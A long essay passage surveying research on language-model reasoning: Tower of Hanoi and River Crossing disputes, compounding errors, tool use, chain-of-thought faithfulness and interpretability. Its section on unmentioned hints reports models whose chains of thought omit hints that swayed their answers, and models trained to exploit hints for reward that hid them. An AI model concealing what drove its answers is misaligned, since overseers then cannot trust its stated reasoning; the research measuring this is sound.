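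In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their finding didn't depend on those puzzles, because accuracy collapses with far fewer disks. A puzzle with 8 disks takes 255 moves, which use about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen acknowledges that models fail well before the token limit, and suggests that they estimate wrongly how much they can write and stop too soon. As evidence, Lawsen cites an outside replication in which a model stopped partway through its list of moves, writing that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to avoid an overlong answer.

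*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the length of the answer is the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had reached, with 10 trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzles were too hard for it, although each request called for only a short answer. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble with as few as 4 disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress.

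This is good evidence that the output limit does not explain failures at 8 disks. It is weaker evidence about whether models can execute the procedure, because a model that starts in the middle of the puzzle must first work out where it is in the procedure, as would a person returning to a half-finished Tower of Hanoi.

### Small errors over many moves

The other general objection is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of completing T steps is p^T. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with p = 0.9999 would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time. They complain that the Apple paper gives neither this baseline nor confidence intervals.

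Researchers first used this argument against language models, before the dispute began. Lawsen traces it to *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper by Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues on the limits of transformers in multi-step tasks, where it supports the view that such models have a basic limitation. Defenders of reasoning models use the same formula to argue that nearly any imperfect system would fail at 8,191 moves in a row, so the failure is weak evidence about reasoning. Both uses assume that a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes, which is why Lawsen rejects the pessimistic conclusion.

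The simple form of the formula doesn't explain the Apple results. At 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 8 disks 97% of the time. A lower constant accuracy doesn't fit either. On 8 disks, the models' first error usually came around move 40 or 50, which suggests about one error every 50 moves. But a model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 53% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those puzzles almost every time. Its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzles.

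Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point by noting that Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. This is stronger evidence than they say, because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the 1,023 moves that solve 10 disks. If Claude was following the standard procedure, it made mistakes in the larger puzzle on moves that it got right in the smaller one. A constant error rate per move would not produce this difference over many responses, though with 25 responses per size, some of it may be chance.

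The team also ran R1 at "temperature zero", where the software always takes the most probable token. R1 then failed at 8 disks instead of 9, so random sampling didn't cause the collapse. A model can still make mistakes at this setting when its most probable token is wrong.

### Crossings that nobody could make

The most embarrassing objection for the Apple team, Shojaee and colleagues, was that some of their River Crossing puzzles had no solution. They had used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, and mathematicians had already shown that six or more pairs cannot cross in one. The models had received zeros on these impossible puzzles. The team has since removed those sizes, and replies that the models mostly failed at a much smaller size, with three pairs and a two-seat boat. That puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and the models typically made their first illegal crossing at the fourth.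 Neither the output limit nor the accumulation of small errors can explain a failure after so few moves.

The reply is right about that, but it addresses a different question. Nobody gave the models a procedure for River Crossing, so the 11-crossing puzzle tests whether they can find a plan under awkward constraints, and they may have failed before they had a plan to execute. The team itself suspects that the models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles on the web.

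Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, again using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 trials per setting. Gemini had little trouble with a two-seat boat. With four seats, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It had the most difficulty with five pairs and three seats, the largest puzzle solvable with a three-seat boat, because very few sequences of crossings work.

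The result for 100 pairs is useful evidence but less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle requires no planning when the boat has four seats. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Gemini evidently wrote out nearly 200 repetitive moves without a mistake, yet it failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about the same length, so the number of moves alone doesn't determine whether a model can carry out a procedure. Each step in the four-seat River Crossing looks like the previous one, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi the model has to keep track of where every disk is.

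Lawsen also objected that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the simulator would have accepted either. A model that followed the prompt may therefore have used tokens searching for the shortest solution unnecessarily.

### When the model may write a program

In all these experiments the models had to write out every move. The Apple team ruled out code because they think a model can use tools successfully without understanding the problem. Their critics let the models write programs instead, and the results were often much better, though the experiments were small.

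Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but doesn't give the number of trials and says there were too few for a proper statistical test. The result is plausible, and it shows that the models could state the procedure. Because solutions to the puzzle are common on the web, they may have done so without being able to work it out themselves.

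Khan and colleagues chose River Crossing, a puzzle for which a ready-made program is less likely to be available. Without tools, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, failed at all but the trivial sizes and sometimes declared a solvable puzzle logically impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the older, conventional GPT-4o solved the puzzle for two to five pairs, usually by running a program that searched through all the possibilities. Such a search takes too long for 20 pairs and four seats, so the models had to find another method. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but mistaken rule, ran it, and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini's first method was also wrong, but it used Python to simulate the crossings, found that the plan failed, and switched to one in which the pairs travel together. Khan and colleagues infer a difference in kind between the two models, but they cite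 only one conversation for each condition, which is little evidence for such a strong conclusion.

The most systematic of these tests is by Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*. They gave the four puzzles to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and to the Chinese model Qwen 3 with and without its thinking mode, with five runs for each combination. They tried four arrangements. The model could answer directly, or write its answer in up to five installments with notes to itself in between. It could also write code and then work through the code itself, or write code for a Python interpreter to run. R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi this many times out of five:

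| Arrangement | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 11 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer in installments | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model works through its own code | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python runs the code | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Comparing the last two rows nearly isolates the effect of execution, since the model turned the puzzle into code in both, though with different prompts. With 9 disks or more, all four models failed every time when they worked through the code themselves and succeeded every time when Python ran it. Five runs is a small sample, but a change from no successes to five in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

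In Blocks World with Python, R1 and the thinking version of Qwen 3 succeeded in all five runs at every size, while V3 succeeded in one of five and the ordinary Qwen 3 in two. A model's score no longer depended on the size of the puzzle, because a correct program works for 13 blocks as well as for 3. It depended on whether the model had written a correct program, and the reasoning models were better at that. In Checker Jumping, no model solved any puzzle under any arrangement, even with three checkers on each side. A short search program can solve a puzzle of that size at once, so the fault must lie in the code that the models wrote or in the way the test was set up. Song and colleagues nevertheless count Checker Jumping among the hard problems that tools cannot overcome.

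Their River Crossing results need more caution. They report that R1 with Python succeeded in four runs out of five at every size up to 13 pairs, and that they kept Apple's original boat, which seats three. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for 7 or more pairs, so either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted invalid solutions.

Tools also help in larger tests, including those that keep answers within models' output limits. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated fresh problems for 44 kinds of task, sized so that the answers would fit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, the Tower of Hanoi problems stopped at 8 disks. Taking away tools lowered overall accuracy by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version.

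### Where the errors come from

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models fail at long procedures by using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number, and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

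Sinha and colleagues first worked out what would happen if accuracy per step stayed constant. From p^T it follows that a model completes a task with probability s up to a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a 693-step task equally often. An improvement that barely changes the score on a single-step test can therefore make the tasks a model can complete at the same success rate ten times as long. The team concludes that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

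The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the text or the models' earlier mistakes caused this, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length had little effect on them. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped. The models had learned to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes made another mistake more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers.

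The team then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed with more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, the same figure as in the calculation for 15 disks. But adding numbers is easier than moving disks, since the order doesn't matter and the model can add them in groups, as the team acknowledges.

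They argue that people have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. They point out that in the Apple experiment, the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. The two groups agree on much of what happened, but Shojaee and colleagues regard the reliable execution of logical steps as part of reasoning, so they still count a failure of execution as a failure of reasoning.

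In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, returned to two of the Apple puzzles. They added a rule that always gives a correct next move in Checker Jumping, which the original experiment lacked. They asked the model for one move at a time, and each request contained the rule and the current position, with no record of earlier moves. Errors therefore can't build up in the text, but the model also has no chance to correct one.

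In the Tower of Hanoi this works well. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, and voting can reduce that. Suppose a model gives the wrong move with probability e, and we keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If the votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e) / e)^k)

For e = 0.08, that is about one in 1,500 when k = 3 and about one in 2.3 million when k = 6. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used a similar method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), and Pushkin and Abbé call that team's success with the Tower of Hanoi a major breakthrough. A language model can thus carry out a very long procedure without an interpreter if other software splits up the work, keeps track of the position and counts the votes.

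In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models were almost never wrong on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. With e = 0.6 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. With 13 checkers on each side, a puzzle of 195 moves, o4-mini never reached the end, with or without voting. When it made a mistake, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. It left one checker out of a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2, on its own hard moves, added an extra blue one. Transformers are known to be weak at copying long runs of the same symbol. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which may be why the models had less trouble writing down the position there.

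The hard moves differed from model to model, so the difficulty isn't in the puzzle itself. Which moves were hard also depended on where the model started. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from its hardest position, and every time when it started two moves earlier and continued through that position. Pushkin and Abbé used this in their method. When the votes on a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time from both the current and the preceding position, and the method takes the votes from those longer runs. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17.

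o4-mini used about 7 million tokens on one solution of 195 moves, or some 36,000 per move, for a puzzle that a short program solves instantly. A model that picks the right checker to move and then miscounts a row of identical letters has made a clerical error rather than a logical one. Judging by these moves, at least, the trouble lies in keeping an exact record, which is what interpreters are best at.

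### Models since GPT-5.5

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, has called the Apple results wrong. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He offered no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiment. The studies above can't confirm or refute his claim about newer models, because the newest model in them is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at low reasoning effort.

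His claim is plausible, given how fast the lengths have grown. GPT-5 could carry out about 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same year. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the tests with renamed blocks, instead calls what the Apple team found an "inference horizon", a limit to how many steps a model's training allows it to follow. Newer models seem to have pushed this limit outward unevenly. A new model's success with 8 or 9 disks would be consistent with either account. To tell them apart, someone would have to keep adding disks, without letting the model run code, and see whether accuracy holds up until the answer is too long to fit or drops before then.

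## Whether the written reasoning matches what the network computes

The larger PaLM model may have used the 48 inches it had just written to compute Tracy's 8 pieces. Or it may have computed the 8 before writing the steps, and then produced the kind of steps that usually come before such an answer. To tell these cases apart, most researchers change the question or the written steps, and a few change the activity inside the network.

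### Hints that go unmentioned

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. An experimenter asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C. The added sentence probably changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggestions in the prompt regularly shifted models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

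Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text to the question changed a model's answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain openly relied on the hint. A second method searched the chains for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these rates of acknowledgment, in percent:

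| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata give this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

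By Claude's judgment, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and their size made little difference. But Claude's judgment and the word search differ by 43 points on the professor's opinion. The word search counts any chain that mentions the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the chain depended on the professor. A chain that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds passes the word search but may fail Claude's test. R1's score also varied between studies. It was 74.8% in this one, nearly double what Chen's team had found, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader criterion and a possible update to the model explain the difference. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for measuring how honest chains of thought are.

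Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the chains contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and usually give only the case for the chosen option.

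The test can also misjudge individual cases, because a model that was unsure between B and C might have switched without the hint. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026) describes a version that uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance. Mentioning the hint also doesn't prove that the model used it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a chain may mention the hint only at the end, when comparing it with an answer the model has already reached. The same paper argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right if faithfulness is a matter of degree, since an account can leave out one influence and still be accurate about the others.

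How the hint affected the answer also matters. It might have led the model to accept an argument it would otherwise have rejected at once, or it might have biased many small judgments slightly toward C. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes to tell these cases apart by having the model continue many times from different points in the chain, which shows where the final answer starts to shift.

So an unmentioned hint shows that the chain is incomplete, but not that the model didn't reason. People who have heard a professor's opinion also tend to find arguments for it, and then give those arguments as their reasons. Models can report hints. In a logic-puzzle experiment that Young describes, R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

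Training may partly explain the omissions. Chen's team found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the hints appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that such training probably doesn't encourage faithful chains.

### Steps cut short or given mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on what the chain contains, whereas hint experiments test whether something is missing from it. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice tests, and collected 100 chains for each question, averaging four sentences. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer at that point, and compared it with the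 answer the model gave after the full chain.

The written steps changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without the steps, but only 28% on AQuA without them and 43% with them. It relied on the steps most where it did badly without them. Steps can also change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing them out raised the score by only one point, yet they influenced the answers more than they did on any other test except AQuA.

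The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of all Huhulians who own at least four is 0.24 × 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The correct 7.2% was available, so the model was clearly using the false number.

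By these measures, larger models' written reasoning was less faithful than smaller models' on most of the tests, and models' reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems. Both results make sense if a model uses its written steps only as far as it needs them. A larger model can answer more questions without written steps, and for those questions the steps are an explanation it adds in response to the prompt.

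Newer models react very differently to mistakes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to GSM8K word problems and asked them to finish. Sometimes the steps were correct and sometimes one equation had a wrong result. With 100 problems in each condition, the percentage of correct answers was:

| Model | Correct opening steps | One arithmetic error |
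|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from a friend and then gives away half of the total. The altered solution gave the sum of 14 and 42 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the wrong figure, noted that the partial solution "had a typo" and got the right answer.

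Lanham's team treated an answer that stays the same despite a mistake in the steps as a sign that the model was ignoring them. Aravindan and Kejriwal treat the same outcome as robustness. Either can be true, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Gemini's remark about the typo is evidence that it read and checked the step. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then gave the right figures without pointing out the wrong one. When a model makes no remark, it may have silently corrected the step or never used it. The test is more informative when the answer changes. GPT-4o-mini's answer of 27 shows that the written 54 influenced it, while Claude's 99% shows much less about how it uses its steps. The opening steps also came from the dataset, and a model might treat its own steps differently.

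In another condition, Aravindan and Kejriwal removed the later steps and asked for the answer straight away. GPT 5.2 scored 98% with or without those steps, and most of the other large models also scored no lower without them. These models now hardly need to write out the rest of the solution to a grade-school problem, so such problems are no longer a good test of whether they rely on it.

### The influence of single steps

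A chain of thought of several thousand tokens may contain some steps that matter and many that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, estimated the effect of each step separately. They altered the numbers in a step slightly, stopped the chain there, added the words "The final result is", and measured how probable the model's eventual answer was as the continuation. Because other steps might make up for the altered one, they did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Let y be the answer the model gives after its full chain, s the step, C the earlier steps, and s′ and C′ the altered versions. The score of the step is

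½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two changes, ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. The researchers called a step "decorative" if its score was at most 0.005, meaning that altering it changed the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average.

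By this standard, nearly 30% of the steps Nemotron3-Super-120B wrote on MATH, a collection of competition problems, were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. Some were checks in which the model appeared to verify its work but gave the same answer whatever the check contained. Only 6.4% of a smaller model's steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

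The method behind these numbers probably undercounts useful steps. Early in a long solution, a model may be unable to give the answer whether or not the current step is correct. Both probabilities are then close to zero, and so is the score, even if every later step builds on this one. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher. They describe their method as approximate and acknowledge that it may miss some of the ways steps affect the answer.

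Their pruning experiment supports the scores, but less strongly than it seems to. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, gave the model the shortened chain and asked for the answer. Accuracy hardly fell, whereas it dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. However, the model may have needed a step to write the chain even if it can read the answer off the finished chain without it. If we delete "4 feet is 48 inches" from Tracy's solution and leave "48 / 6 = 8", the model will still answer 8, but it needed the conversion to get the 48.

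A further experiment avoids this problem. The team trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned chains and had it solve new problems from scratch. The trained model used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and was still right 88% of the time, so at least a third of what it used to write was unnecessary.

There is also evidence that the network processes used and unused steps differently. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then examined cases where a model had written a correct check, ignored it, and given a wrong answer because of earlier errors. Adding the difference to the model's activity at the check led it to the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. When an interpreter runs a program, by contrast, each executed line takes effect whether or not the model uses it.

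### Dots and swapped steps

Even if many steps have no effect, the benefit of writing them doesn't seem to come only from having more tokens to compute with. Wei and colleagues found that rows of dots did not help the models of 2022, and Lanham's team later confirmed this on all eight of their tests. Lanham's team also had a language model reword the steps, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably did not carry useful information beyond its meaning.

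In 2024, however, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman of New York University showed that dots could take the place of a readable chain of thought. This is compatible with the earlier findings because the 2024 team trained its own models to use the dots on artificial problems, whereas the earlier teams gave dots to models that had never learned to use them. A network can therefore do useful computation while producing meaningless text, but it doesn't do so automatically. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

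In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained models to find paths through mazes, using examples that gave the correct steps of a search procedure followed by the solution. Models trained on incorrect or irrelevant steps instead were no worse at finding solutions. Even the models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

The maze results are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct steps before it. They also show that training on steps can help for reasons other than their meaning. They are weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models. The maze models were small and trained only on mazes, whereas pretraining on trillions of words strongly favors learning that what follows "48 / 6 =" depends on the 48.

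The content of a chain of thought probably matters on long tasks. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models with a chain of thought could add up far longer lists of numbers than models without one. A few extra dots would not explain that difference in models that were not trained to use them, so something in the chain must have recorded the running total. Together with the results on AQuA and the science questions, this suggests that chains of thought are most trustworthy as records of what the network computes when the task is too long for the network to do without them.

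### Computation that never reaches the page

To learn what the network does between written steps, researchers trace how activity passes from layer to layer and then alter it, since experiments on text can only show that a step matters. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the size of the sum, and another determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from people's writing, but had developed a different method of adding while learning to predict the results.

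The explanation is unfaithful, but the network combined two partial results rather than just looking up a memorized sum. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and that together favor the right answer. This method differs from both the school procedure and a table of stored answers, and it may help explain why models that don't write out their steps are good at short sums and unreliable at long ones.

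Lindsey's team also found an unwritten step in the model's answer to a factual question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the researchers identified internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that it was using the intermediate result. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Tian Ye and colleagues trained a small model on artificial school mathematics problems and found that they could tell from its internal activity which quantities the solution would need before the model wrote them down. This is evidence of planning ahead, though Millière and Buckner warn that information present in a network isn't necessarily used.

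Any system that follows rules also has to keep track of which role each thing plays. A network that recorded only the words in "cats chase dogs" couldn't distinguish it from "dogs chase cats". Symbolic systems such as logic and programming languages handle this with variables and positions. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a three-stage mechanism for this in language models. When a model has to continue the pattern in "sun tree sun, cup door", its early layers convert the words into abstract variables, so that the first group has the form A B A. Its middle layers predict that the next variable is A, and its late layers look up the word that A now stands for and produce "cup".

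The broadest study of this kind comes from a team led by Thomas McCoy of Yale, whose earlier work showed that models do better when the right answer is probable text. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the lists of numbers inside a network amount to a set of items with assigned places. In their equation, the list of numbers for a whole expression is

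W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers representing an item, such as "cats", and rᵢ is a list representing its role, such as subject. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in fᵢ by every number in rᵢ, so "cats as subject" and "cats as object" give different results. The sum combines the results for all the pairs, and W and b convert the total into the format the network uses.

The team fitted this equation to GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, while the model worked on six kinds of task. These included sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning active sentences into passive ones. They then replaced the model's internal representation of each problem with the one from the equation and let the model continue. Its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. A control version that recorded which items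 were present but not their places did worse.

A good imitation might still differ from what the network relies on, so the researchers also made precise edits to the network's representations. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. When they subtracted the part of the representation that stood for 3 in that position and added the part for 8, the model usually answered −34, the correct answer to −2 + 8 × −4. They could also change a sentence's representation so that "polite" described the economists instead of the tourists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model behaved as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

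Further tests showed that the equation could usually predict how the network would represent an item in a particular role, even if the researchers had not used that combination to fit it. The network must therefore combine items and roles systematically rather than store "cats as subject" as a separate unit. The exception was arithmetic, where the predictions were no better than the team's baseline. This fits Nikankin's finding that models do sums with a collection of special-purpose tricks.

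In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* reported that McCoy compared these models to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only from a distance. The comparison fits the team's finding that there is structure in how networks represent a problem. McCoy and colleagues did not study how networks build these representations or use them afterwards. They also had to guess the roles in advance, and used short problems in fixed formats. They conclude that networks are close to being symbolic systems but not quite there, since about one edit in ten failed.

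McCoy and colleagues also note that networks with such orderly representations should handle familiar words in unfamiliar positions well, yet many studies have found that they don't. They suggest that a network may form orderly representations only for the kinds of combinations in its training data. If so, a model can follow the rules of a problem in a familiar form but fail to follow them when someone renames the blocks.

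### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains much of the same evidence more skeptically. In the *Quanta* essay he proposes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model pieces together a plausible new solution from the enormous number of worked solutions it absorbed in training. The chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a good continuation more likely, much as a person may mumble to jog their memory, and doesn't describe a process of reasoning. Kambhampati argues that, given how language models learn, describing their reasoning step by step before solving a problem would be much harder for them than guessing the solution.

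If the words serve mainly as prompts, that would explain why many steps have no effect, why the maze models could learn from irrelevant ones, and why dots sometimes suffice. It would also explain why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and training can reward the patterns that led to correct ones. The hypothesis also fits the fact that models often give the answer to a famous riddle when the question has changed. Related evidence comes from researchers at Oxford and the Allen Institute for AI, who found that language models extend word patterns by analogy with examples rather than by strict grammatical rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*. People seem to do the same, though, so relying on analogy doesn't distinguish models from people.

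Several findings are hard to reconcile with retrieval in any ordinary sense. GSM8K is public, so if GPT-4o-mini had retrieved a stored solution to the problem about Mark's buttons, it should have answered 28. Instead it halved 54, a false value the experimenters had given it. When Lindsey's team replaced Texas with California, the answer changed to California's capital. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe does end in a kind of retrieval, but the network retrieves the current value of a variable in the prompt, as a computer program does. o1-preview also solved more than a third of the Blocks World problems in which random strings had replaced all the names.

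Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a model may retrieve the method and fill in the details from the prompt. This is plausible for word problems but less convincing for the unit distance problem, which had no published solution to retrieve. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the achievement and says "we are in wondrous times". But if approximate retrieval includes assembling known pieces into a proof that nobody had found, it covers much of what mathematicians do, and the term no longer identifies much that models lack.

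Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would, and told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at its chain of thought for the proof. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, rather than the original text. Even the original would not settle whether the model reasons that way, since the experiments above show that a convincing chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer. The proof is correct, and readers can check it without knowing how the model found it.

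The retrieval hypothesis would be easier to judge if it included a definite prediction, such as that a model's accuracy falls steadily as problems become less similar to anything in its training data. Researchers could test this on models whose training data are public, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, but not on the models that have solved open problems, because their developers keep the training data secret.

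## Handing the calculation to a Python interpreter

The bakers at the Beverly Hills Bakery bake 200 loaves of bread. They sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves do they have left? The answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, show a language model's solution in ordinary language. The model added 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracted 132 and then 6 from 200, and answered 62. In their own method, program-aided language models (PAL), the model writes a Python program and Python's interpreter works out the answer. For the bakery, the program comes to this:

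```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold_morning = 93
loaves_sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

Python prints 74. This is an odd example to use in support of an interpreter, because the arithmetic in the wrong solution is correct. 93 + 39 is 132, and 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. The model's mistake was to subtract the returned loaves, and Python would also have printed 62 if the program had had a minus sign before `loaves_returned`.

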